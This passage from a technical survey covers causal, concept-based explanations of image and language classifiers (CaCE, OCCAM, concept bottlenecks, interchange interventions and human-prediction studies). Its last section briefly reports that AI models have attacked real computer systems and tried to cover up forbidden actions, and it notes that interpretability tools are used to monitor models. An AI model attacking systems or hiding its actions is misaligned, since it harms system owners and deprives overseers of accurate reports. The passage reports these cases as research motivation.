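Concepts can replace pixels as the causal variables if we can change one concept in an image without changing anything else that affects the classifier. Researchers can do this with artificial images, but with photographs it is hard to do and hard to check. A concept such as the presence of a bicycle is a macro-variable, a variable that summarises many fine-grained ones, here thousands of pixels. Ten concepts that are each present or absent have only 1,024 combinations, far fewer than the possible sets of pixels in a photograph.

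### Grouping images by their effects

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, defined macro-variables without starting from a list of concepts. They asked which features of an image cause some behaviour $T$, such as a person's answer to a question. In their main example, two hidden coin flips determine the image, which contains a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads and a horizontal bar if the second does. The behaviour depends on the horizontal bar and on the first coin itself, but not on the vertical bar.

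Suppose the probability that $T = 1$ is 0.1, plus 0.5 if there is a horizontal bar and 0.3 if the first coin landed heads. The table compares images we observe with images we make ourselves.

| Bars in the image | Probability if observed | Probability if we make the image |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.75 |

A vertical bar that we observe tells us that the first coin landed heads. If we draw the bar ourselves, the coin is still equally likely to have landed either way, so it adds 0.15 on average. In general, if $h$ stands for the hidden conditions,

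$$P(T \mid \text{man}(I = i)) = \sum_h P(T \mid I = i, h)\,P(h),$$

where "man" means that someone has manipulated the image.

The observational partition groups images that have the same probability when observed, and the causal partition groups those that have the same probability when manipulated. This example has four observational classes and two causal ones. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause as the variable that records an image's causal class, which here is whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

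*Visual Causal Feature Learning* proves that a causal class is almost always a union of whole observational classes. Researchers can therefore group images using observations alone, then do one experiment per group. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. If the horizontal bar and the coin each added 0.4, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.5, but creating those images in an experiment would give probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, respectively. With limited data, a near coincidence could also lead researchers to group images with different causal effects.

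In their first experiment, they trained a small network to predict the effects of such images and used it to find the smallest change that would alter $T$. At first, nearly 40% of the changes failed to alter $T$. They added both the failures and the successes to the training data and retrained the network, and after 20 rounds about 6% failed. The network had learned to add or remove the horizontal bar and leave the vertical one alone. In a second experiment, people judged whether altered images of handwritten digits showed a particular digit. The successful changes grew larger with training because they had to alter whole strokes.

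The second experiment avoided adversarial examples because people supplied the judgements. If $T$ were a classifier's label, an invisible change that altered the label would count as a success.

The definition also becomes less informative for a classifier. Only the image affects a classifier's output, so the two partitions are the same, and each class contains all the images with the same output. The visual cause is then equivalent to the output. This grouping is correct, but it doesn't tell us what the images in a group have in common. Later methods mostly start from concepts that people already have words for.

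### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured how much a concept $C$ changes a classifier's score $f(I)$ on average:

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)].$$

In this causal model, concepts such as objects and lighting cause the image, and the image determines the classifier's score. Setting a concept $C$ to 1 or 0 leaves the other concepts unchanged.

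One of their examples is a bicycle classifier in a world where cars and bicycles often appear together. Suppose the classifier scores 1,000 street photographs, giving 0.9 to those with a bicycle and 0.1 to those without, whether or not they show a car.

| | With bicycle | Without bicycle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With car | 400 | 100 | 0.74 |
| Without car | 100 | 400 | 0.26 |

Photographs with cars score 0.48 higher on average, but the causal concept effect of cars is zero. If we edit a car into every photograph that lacks one, and then edit the cars out of all 1,000, the average score is 0.5 in both cases because half the photographs still contain a bicycle. If the classifier instead added 0.1 for a car, the observed difference would be 0.58 and the causal effect 0.1.

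Goyal and colleagues tested this on images they could edit exactly. Some showed a single bar, which the classifier had to label horizontal or vertical, with the colour red as the concept. Others were photographs of bathrooms and showers, with a cut-out object pasted onto some. The table compares the true effect with three other numbers: the estimate from pairs of images made by a generative model, the observed difference without any intervention, and the score from TCAV, an earlier method that measures how sensitive a network's output is to a concept's direction in its activations.

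| Images | Concept present in each class | True effect | Estimate | Observed difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The observed difference and TCAV exaggerated the concept's importance every time. The generative model did much better, but its task was easy because the pasted object always had the same size and position. A second version of the method, which edits a given photograph instead of generating a new pair, estimated the last effect at only 0.35. For photographs of celebrities, Goyal and colleagues had no true effect to compare their estimates with, so they used estimates from another generative model instead.

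As with counterfactual images, the generative model may have learned that cars and bicycles tend to appear together, and add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. More recent generators produce better images, but *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) still describes a trade-off between controlling the chosen concept faithfully and preserving the identity of what is in the picture.

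### Removing objects from photographs

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, edit existing photographs and need only the classifier's outputs. A language model that can process images, Gemma 3, lists the concepts it finds in a photograph $x$. A second model, SAM 3, marks the pixels that belong to each concept, and a third, LaMa, fills that region with plausible surroundings. If $\tilde{x}_k$ is the photograph without concept $k$ and $\hat{y}$ is the original label, the concept's contribution is

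$$s_k = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_k).$$

OCCAM was compared on 15,380 photographs with CE-FAM, a method that uses the network's activations. For ResNet50, removing one of OCCAM's concepts lowered the classifier's confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept in each photograph lowered it by 94% for OCCAM and 84% for CE-FAM. OCCAM also found a usable region in 99.6% of photographs, while CE-FAM did so in 82.0%. In another test, concepts were ranked across many images for a version of CLIP. Removing the third most influential concept reduced the model's accuracy from 69% to 23%, and removing all three reduced it to 7%.

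These large drops are weak evidence that OCCAM has found what the classifier uses, because erasing a macaw from a photograph should lower the "macaw" score however the classifier recognises macaws. In one example, a report generated from OCCAM's results concludes that the classifier relies on "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw" but hardly on the beak or eye. Those four names probably all refer to the whole bird, so removing that region can't show which of the bird's features matter. The classifier may still use the beak, since removing it could have little effect if the rest of the bird is enough for the label. The comparison with CE-FAM excluded only regions that covered at least 99% of the image, so OCCAM may owe some of its advantage to removing larger regions.

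The filled region may also contain traces that the classifier reacts to, as with masked images. To rule this out, Russo and colleagues compared the original and edited photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in another network's representation of them. The distances were small, 0.76 and 1.20 on two datasets, so the team concluded that removing the concepts, rather than traces of the editing, caused the drops in confidence. But a small average difference between collections doesn't rule out traces that change the label of a particular image, since adversarial changes can be invisible. A more informative test would fill in regions of the same size that contain none of the concepts and measure how far confidence falls.

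Russo and colleagues also had language models and 30 people rate reports that summarised OCCAM's results for whole classes. The reports scored 4.78 out of 5 when a language model could query the results as a structured database, and 4.31 when it received them as plain text. The raters judged the reports against images and did not know what the classifier used, so these scores measure plausibility.

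### Absent concepts and combinations

A classifier may use the absence of a concept as well as its presence, but we can only remove concepts that are in the picture. For example, the unit that outputs 1 when $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \ge 0.52$ outputs 1 for an input that contains only $A$. Adding $C$ changes the output to 0, so the absence of $C$ was one of the causes of the original output. A method that only removes concepts would find $A$ but miss $C$.

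*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that image classifiers commonly use the absence of a concept as evidence, especially to distinguish similar classes. A network may label a dog an Irish setter partly because it lacks the snout of another breed. To find such causes, the researchers explain the "Irish setter" score on photographs of dogs that do have that snout, which lowers the score. The causal concept effect includes absences in principle, because it also requires adding the concept to images that lack it.

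Removing concepts one at a time can also miss causes when either of two concepts is enough for the label. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) therefore look for sufficient and necessary explanations made of concepts instead of pixels. They erase concepts from a network's activations rather than from the image. For some images that a network labelled "ship", keeping only the concept "harbour" preserved the label, which suggests the network relies on the background.

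To avoid testing every combination, they assume that restoring an erased concept never makes the network lose the original label. They report evidence for this assumption in their networks, but the example unit and Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph show that it does not hold for every classifier.

### When one concept changes another

Goyal and colleagues assume that we can change one concept and leave the others alone, and they point out that this fails for concepts that exclude each other. Chalupka and colleagues describe a related problem with macro-variables that depend on the same pixels, such as the average brightness of an image and the presence of a shape. To intervene on one, we have to find a new image in which it changes and the other doesn't, and sometimes no such image exists.

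Erasing concepts from activations doesn't avoid the problem, as Canizales and colleagues note. Suppose an image gives a network's two hidden units the values (3, 1). "Harbour" corresponds to the direction (1, 0) and "sea" to (0.8, 0.6). If we measure a concept's strength by the dot product of its direction and the hidden values, harbour has a strength of 3 and sea has 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. The simplest way to erase harbour is to set the first value to zero, but this also lowers sea to 0.6. To keep sea at 3, we would have to change the hidden values to (0, 5), which may be off-distribution.

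We also have to choose which changes to allow. Suppose a classifier of job applications adds 0.05 for each year of experience and ignores age. Changing only an applicant's age has no effect on the score. But if being ten years older typically gives applicants six more years of experience, and we let experience change too, the score rises by 0.3. The first result describes the classifier, while the second also depends on a causal model of the applicants.

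*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the second kind of effect to test explanation methods for text classifiers. It defines causal models for three tasks: detecting disease, screening job applications and predicting workplace violence. When a concept is changed, the concepts that depend on it are updated, and a language model writes a new text from the resulting values. The language model's other inputs, including a template and an imaginary author, stay the same. The true effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and new texts.

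Toker and colleagues used these true effects to check whether explanation methods estimate and rank them correctly. The best methods compared each text with similar texts that differed in the concept, but they still had substantial room for improvement. Some language models, such as GPT-4o, hardly responded to changes in demographic concepts, possibly because their developers had trained them not to. The effects are exact for the artificial process that generates the texts. However, when one concept changes, a language model may also change unrelated wording, and the measured effect includes the classifier's response to those changes.

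### Classifiers built from concepts

Nobody has to edit an image if the classifier itself computes the concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts $V$ from the input $X$, then predicts the label $Y$ from them:

$$P(Y, V \mid X) = P(Y \mid V)\,P(V \mid X).$$

We can set "has a yellow belly" to zero in the middle of a concept bottleneck model and compute the new label exactly. But such a model usually replaces an ordinary classifier instead of explaining an existing one. The same is true of the image generator that Oueslati and colleagues built around a concept bottleneck. Users can switch its concepts on and off, but because it preserves correlations between features, switching off one concept may also alter others.

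Even in a bottleneck model, a concept's name can be misleading. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained one to identify 200 bird species from 112 visual features. It predicted the features with 97.7% accuracy. They then set each feature to absent in turn and measured how much the output changed. Features that were already absent accounted for 58.4% of the total change.

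This can't be the legitimate use of absence that Hesse and colleagues describe, because setting an absent feature to absent should change nothing. More likely, the model gives absent features small scores above zero, and those scores contain information about the species that the features' names don't convey. In Rountree and colleagues' own design, an absent concept contributes almost nothing to the output, and absent features accounted for only 8.7% of the change.

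They also tested the design on controlling a simulated aircraft. When they mislabelled 10% of the concepts in the training data, the share of the effect that came from concepts actually present fell from 97% to 72%, although the model predicted the concepts almost as accurately as before. Predicting concepts accurately is therefore poor evidence that a model's output depends on them in the way their names suggest.

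### What does a name settle?

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is causally opaque to someone who can't understand the causal structure of its decision-making, and semantically opaque to someone for whom the features it uses have no meaning. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction and treats the two kinds as independent. For example, the causal structure of the unit with inputs $A$, $B$ and $C$ is easy to understand, but nobody can say what the unit responds to until they know what the inputs represent. Conversely, someone might know that a network uses the colour of a bird's wings and the shape of its beak without knowing how it combines them.

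Naming a variable can reduce semantic opacity if the name fits. It doesn't show whether or how the variable affects the output, or that the model's causes match those in the world, a property that De Felice and colleagues call causal reliability. They describe a model that predicts whether a coloured digit is odd or even from its number and its colour. The model is easy to understand, but it isn't causally reliable, because colour doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even. In a causal graph of the model, the arrow from colour to the prediction is still correct, and it reveals the model's mistake.

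De Felice and colleagues' models arrange the concepts in a causal graph. In a hiring example, attractiveness affects whether an applicant counts as qualified, which affects whether the model recommends hiring. When they fixed "qualified", attractiveness no longer had any effect on the recommendation. In three ordinary bottleneck models, where every concept has its own arrow to the output, attractiveness still had an effect of 12 to 22 percentage points.

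The named concepts may still leave out some of the information a model uses. On an artificial dataset about lung disease, De Felice and colleagues removed some of the concepts, and an ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 56.0%. The accuracy of their model fell only from 71.4% to 70.8%. Their model made up for the missing concepts by computing unnamed numbers from the input and using them to set the weights between the named concepts. People can read the graph and the weights, but they can't tell from the names why a particular input produced those weights.

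Chalupka and colleagues' causal partition suggests a test for whether a list of concepts is complete. If two images agree on every concept in the list but the classifier gives them different outputs, the list leaves out a cause. A photograph of a bus and an adversarial copy that looks identical to it agree on every concept people would use to describe them, yet the classifier labels them differently. No list of such concepts can therefore be complete for a classifier with adversarial examples of this kind, although a list may still predict most of the classifier's labels on ordinary photographs.

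## Do simplified causal models help people predict a classifier?

Simplified explanations can help people predict what a system will do, at least when the system follows a few simple rules. Researchers have hardly tested whether a simplified causal model of a neural network helps in the same way. They know more about the errors that simplifying introduces, because they can measure how often a simple model is wrong about a network and, with newer methods, identify the inputs it is wrong about.

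### Different models for different inputs

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70% is hard to act on, because it doesn't show which inputs the causal model is right about. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) address this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* by using several simple models, each for some of the inputs.

They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10, until it was right on all 1,000 possible inputs. Each of their high-level models has one intermediate variable, $P$. In one model, $P = X + Y$ and the answer is $P + Z$. In others, $P$ is the sum of another pair or just one of the numbers. In the trivial model, $P$ is the whole sum and the output copies it, so the model is always right but leaves out how the network adds.

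Distributed alignment search (DAS) could find $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately in the first four layers, and only the complete sum in layer 11. In the layers between, every causal model except the trivial one was only partly accurate. The causal model with $X + Y$ did better than those with the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so $X$ is available when it processes $Y$, but $Z$ is not.

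A combined model divides the inputs into groups and uses a different rule for each. For example,

$$P = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \le 3,\\ y + z & \text{if } 3 < x \le 6,\\ x + y + z & \text{if } x > 6. \end{cases}$$

The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs that it doesn't leave to the trivial model. Here the strength is 60%, since $x$ is 6 or less in 600 of the 1,000 inputs. A combined model that leaves every input to the trivial model is always perfectly faithful, but its strength is zero.

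To choose the groups, Pîslar and colleagues tried swaps between every pair of inputs. They then assigned inputs to each model, starting with those whose swaps succeeded most often, and stopped before the model's IIA fell below a chosen threshold. In layer 7, combined models covered more inputs than any of their parts at thresholds of 90% to 100%, but combining models made no difference at 80%.

In a second task, GPT-2 classified formulas such as "not ($X$ and not $Y$)" as true or false. With a threshold of 100%, single causal models covered at most half of the 64 inputs, some pairs covered 75%, and one pair covered 88%.

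The 75% is less impressive than it looks, because two sets of activations with no influence on the output could reach it. In half of the 64 inputs, $Y$ determines the answer whatever $X$ is, so swapping $X$ should change nothing, and swapping activations with no influence always gives that result. $X$ has the same value in 16 of the other 32 inputs, so swaps between those should change nothing either. One model can cover the first 32 inputs and a second model can cover the 16, which makes 48 of 64, or 75%. Only the 88% is higher than such activations could reach. The addition task is a better test, because a model aligned with such activations could perfectly cover at most a tenth of the inputs in that task.

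The thresholds also apply only to swaps between inputs in the same group. If two models each cover half of the inputs, the score excludes half of all possible swaps.

### Finding where an abstraction holds

Someone who wants to use a combined model on a new input has to know which group the input belongs to. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, therefore look for a rule that separates the inputs where an abstraction holds from those where it fails. Their method has four steps:

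1. Keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find an alignment for a high-level variable, for instance with DAS.
3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to that group.

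The BERT study's search for such groups allowed no failed swaps, and it had nothing like the fourth step.

Li and colleagues tried the method on Gemma-2, which read ten short statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. They tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs were connected. The large group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, so the hypothesis held near the ends of the list but not in the middle. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by inspecting each position, while Li and colleagues found it from the graph.

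People can easily apply the rule "first three or last", and IIA was 90% on new inputs that met it. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder had an IIA of 98%, but its rule is much harder for people to apply. Simplifying the description of where an abstraction holds therefore has a drawback too.

In another test, GPT-2 small had to evaluate $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3$, where each $o$ records whether two items in the input are equal or different. Li and colleagues started with a model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS aligned this variable with an early site in the network, with an IIA of about 78%. They then split the inputs by whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true. When it is false, the answer is just $o_3$, so activations that store only $o_3$ can be mistaken for the final answer. They therefore added "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a variable, and repeating the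 procedure on it separated out $o_1$. Studying where the simpler models failed led to a model of the whole calculation.

High scores within a group can be uninformative. Li and colleagues also looked for the variable that stores a city's main language in Llama-3.1. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so swapping activations with no influence would also score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment has not captured language in general. The result for Gemma-2 is stronger evidence because its group includes several positions, and a swap between them should change the answer.

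### Does a verified account predict behaviour on new kinds of input?

If a network solves a task by a known method, we might expect it to be right on a new kind of input when it still uses that method and less reliable when it doesn't. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta.

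One task asks whether an item's price is between two others. The model was right 96% of the time with prices in dollars and 91% with prices in lira. To predict whether it is right about a new input $x$, Huang and colleagues take the activations aligned with a high-level variable and copy them into runs on $k$ earlier inputs, $b_1, \dots, b_k$, that the model answered correctly. In the simplest case, where the variable alone determines the answer, the score is

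$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{x\to b_i} = N(x)\big].$$

If the model computed the variable in the usual way, its answer to $x$ should carry over to the other runs. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way and that the answer is therefore less likely to be right.

They compared this with the model's own confidence and with probes trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. They measured the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the best version of each method on five of the ten kinds of change they made to the inputs.

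| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Swapping the variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, lira for dollars | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Swapping the variable did best on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs, where a probe or the model's confidence did better on three of the five tasks. Knowing the mechanism seems most useful when the inputs change, which is also when people most need a warning.

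Higher IIA generally went with better predictions, except when IIA was close to 100%. Some activations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model easily computes the variables these activations represent, whether or not its final answer is right. An accurate account of one step may therefore reveal little about later mistakes.

These results should carry over to other classifiers if someone can write down a plausible high-level causal model. Several of the tasks are classification in a broad sense, since the model answers yes or no or picks a letter. But for photographs, nobody can say which variables should come between the pixels and the label "ladybug". The exam questions are the closest comparison, because they cover many subjects and the researchers knew nothing about the mechanism except how the model handles multiple choice. On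 familiar exam questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide, at 0.81 against 0.79.

In all of this work, a computer makes the prediction, and it predicts only whether the network is right, not which answer the network will give.

### Explanations in words

People might find explanations in ordinary language easier to use. In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) train a language model to explain classifiers that take an image and a text together, such as detectors of offensive memes.

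The classifier first turns the meme into a list of numbers, $c$, and its last layers turn $c$ into a label. CAuSE passes $c$ to GPT-2, which writes a sentence such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". A second set of layers, built like the classifier's last ones, receives the scores that GPT-2 gave to possible words and has to produce the classifier's label. The training loss is

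$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{label}} + L_{\text{swap}} + L_{\text{weights}}.$$

The first term rewards sentences like those in a set of reference explanations, and the second rewards matching labels. For the third, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take two inputs, swap a random 20% of the units between them in both sets of layers, and penalise any difference in the results. The fourth keeps the weights of the two sets similar.

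The CAuSE paper tested faithfulness by altering $c$ until the classifier's label changed and checking whether the explainer's label changed with it. The faithfulness score combined this result with the share of cases in which GPT-2 still produced a usable label. Across four classifiers and three datasets, CAuSE scored between 25 and 81 out of 100 and beat two versions trained without swaps in 10 of 12 comparisons.

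This test checks only the label, not the reason that follows "because". Their proof that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier has the same problem. The proof assumes that GPT-2 and the layers around it pass $c$ unchanged to a copy of the classifier's last layers. A copy matches the classifier under interventions, but this doesn't guarantee that the sentence GPT-2 writes along the way is true.

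In one example, a classifier answered yes to the question "Is a storm going on?" about a black and white photograph. CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white", which Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier may rely on a shortcut. Giving the classifier the same scene in colour would test whether it does.

Two people also rated 150 explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. CAuSE scored 2.49 for how well its reasons supported the classifier's answers, compared with 2.29 for the version trained only to write explanations. For fluency, CAuSE scored 2.79 and the other version scored 3.09. The raters could see the classifier's answers, so their scores don't measure whether the explanations help people predict those answers.

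### When people make the predictions

People's own ratings are a poor measure of how well they understand something. In experiments by Rozenblit and Keil in 2002, people rated their understanding of devices such as zips and locks quite highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked. A better test of an explanation is whether readers can use it to predict what the system will do next.

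Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 people to test how useful attribution methods are. These methods score the parts of an input by their importance to the output. How much a method helped people understand a system varied widely across three realistic scenarios. Colin and colleagues concluded that researchers should develop methods that give people other kinds of information, instead of only refining the scores.

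People can also prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it. In 2023, Warren and colleagues showed people the decisions of an AI system that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some people read causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank many units". Others read counterfactual explanations, such as that John could have stayed under the limit by drinking less. The counterfactual group was more satisfied and trusted the system more, but both kinds of explanation improved people's predictions by the same amount.

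A short causal explanation can fail because people also draw on what they already know. Someone who reads that six units of alcohol put John over the limit may wonder whether he had eaten, and hesitate to predict the same for the next person who drinks six. Many psychology experiments have found that people draw fewer conclusions from a cause once they think of other conditions necessary for its effect. If the classifier ignores food, saying so in the explanation could prevent the mistake, but would make the explanation longer.

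Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested simplification directly in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They explained a small program of logical rules, not a neural network. One of their examples classifies a flower as scented if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water if it grows in water or in mud.

They simplified explanations in two ways. Removal leaves out a detail that is the same in every example, such as spiky leaves if all the flowers have them. Clustering merges details with the same effect, so "water" and "mud" both become "water or mud". If $m$ is the simplification, $P$ the program and $F$ the facts about a flower, they require

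$$m\big(\mathrm{Solve}(P, F)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(m(P), m(F)\big)$$

for every flower in a chosen set. This has the same form as the condition for an exact transformation, except that only the input varies.

Participants saw two explained examples each of a flower, a mushroom and a cactus, then classified six new ones of each kind without explanations. The paper reports 99 participants, although its four groups add up to 97. People who read clustered explanations made fewer mistakes than those who read the full ones, whether or not the researchers had also removed details. Removing details alone had no significant effect on accuracy. People whose explanations were clustered and had details removed answered faster than those who read full or only clustered explanations. Neither confidence nor ratings of usefulness differed significantly between the groups, so people didn't seem to notice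 that the simpler explanations had helped them.

The evidence on accuracy is fairly weak. The overall test was only just significant, at p = 0.049. The two differences had p-values of 0.009 and 0.016, and neither is below 0.0083, the threshold under a strict correction for the six possible comparisons among four groups. The group with removal alone had only 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect there.

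The design also could not show the errors that simplifying can cause, because Saribatur and colleagues chose simplifications that were exact for all the examples, including the new ones. Someone who had never read that spiky leaves matter would wrongly expect a smooth-leaved flower outside that set to be scented. An experiment on a real classifier would have to include such cases, because a simplified model of a neural network usually has exceptions. It could give one group the rule that Gemma-2 finds statements by position, give another the same rule with the warning that it fails in the middle of the list, and compare the two groups' predictions for every position.

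### Giving up on a complete account

Two large AI companies have moved away from trying to explain their networks completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, using experiments to measure its progress.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. It now gives priority to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at different levels of abstraction.

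This is partly because a complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also describes more urgent needs. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may learn less from reading it. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what led to this. For questions like these, an account of the few variables behind one decision may be enough.

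Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Like CAuSE, these tools produce explanations that people can read easily but can't check just by reading them. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
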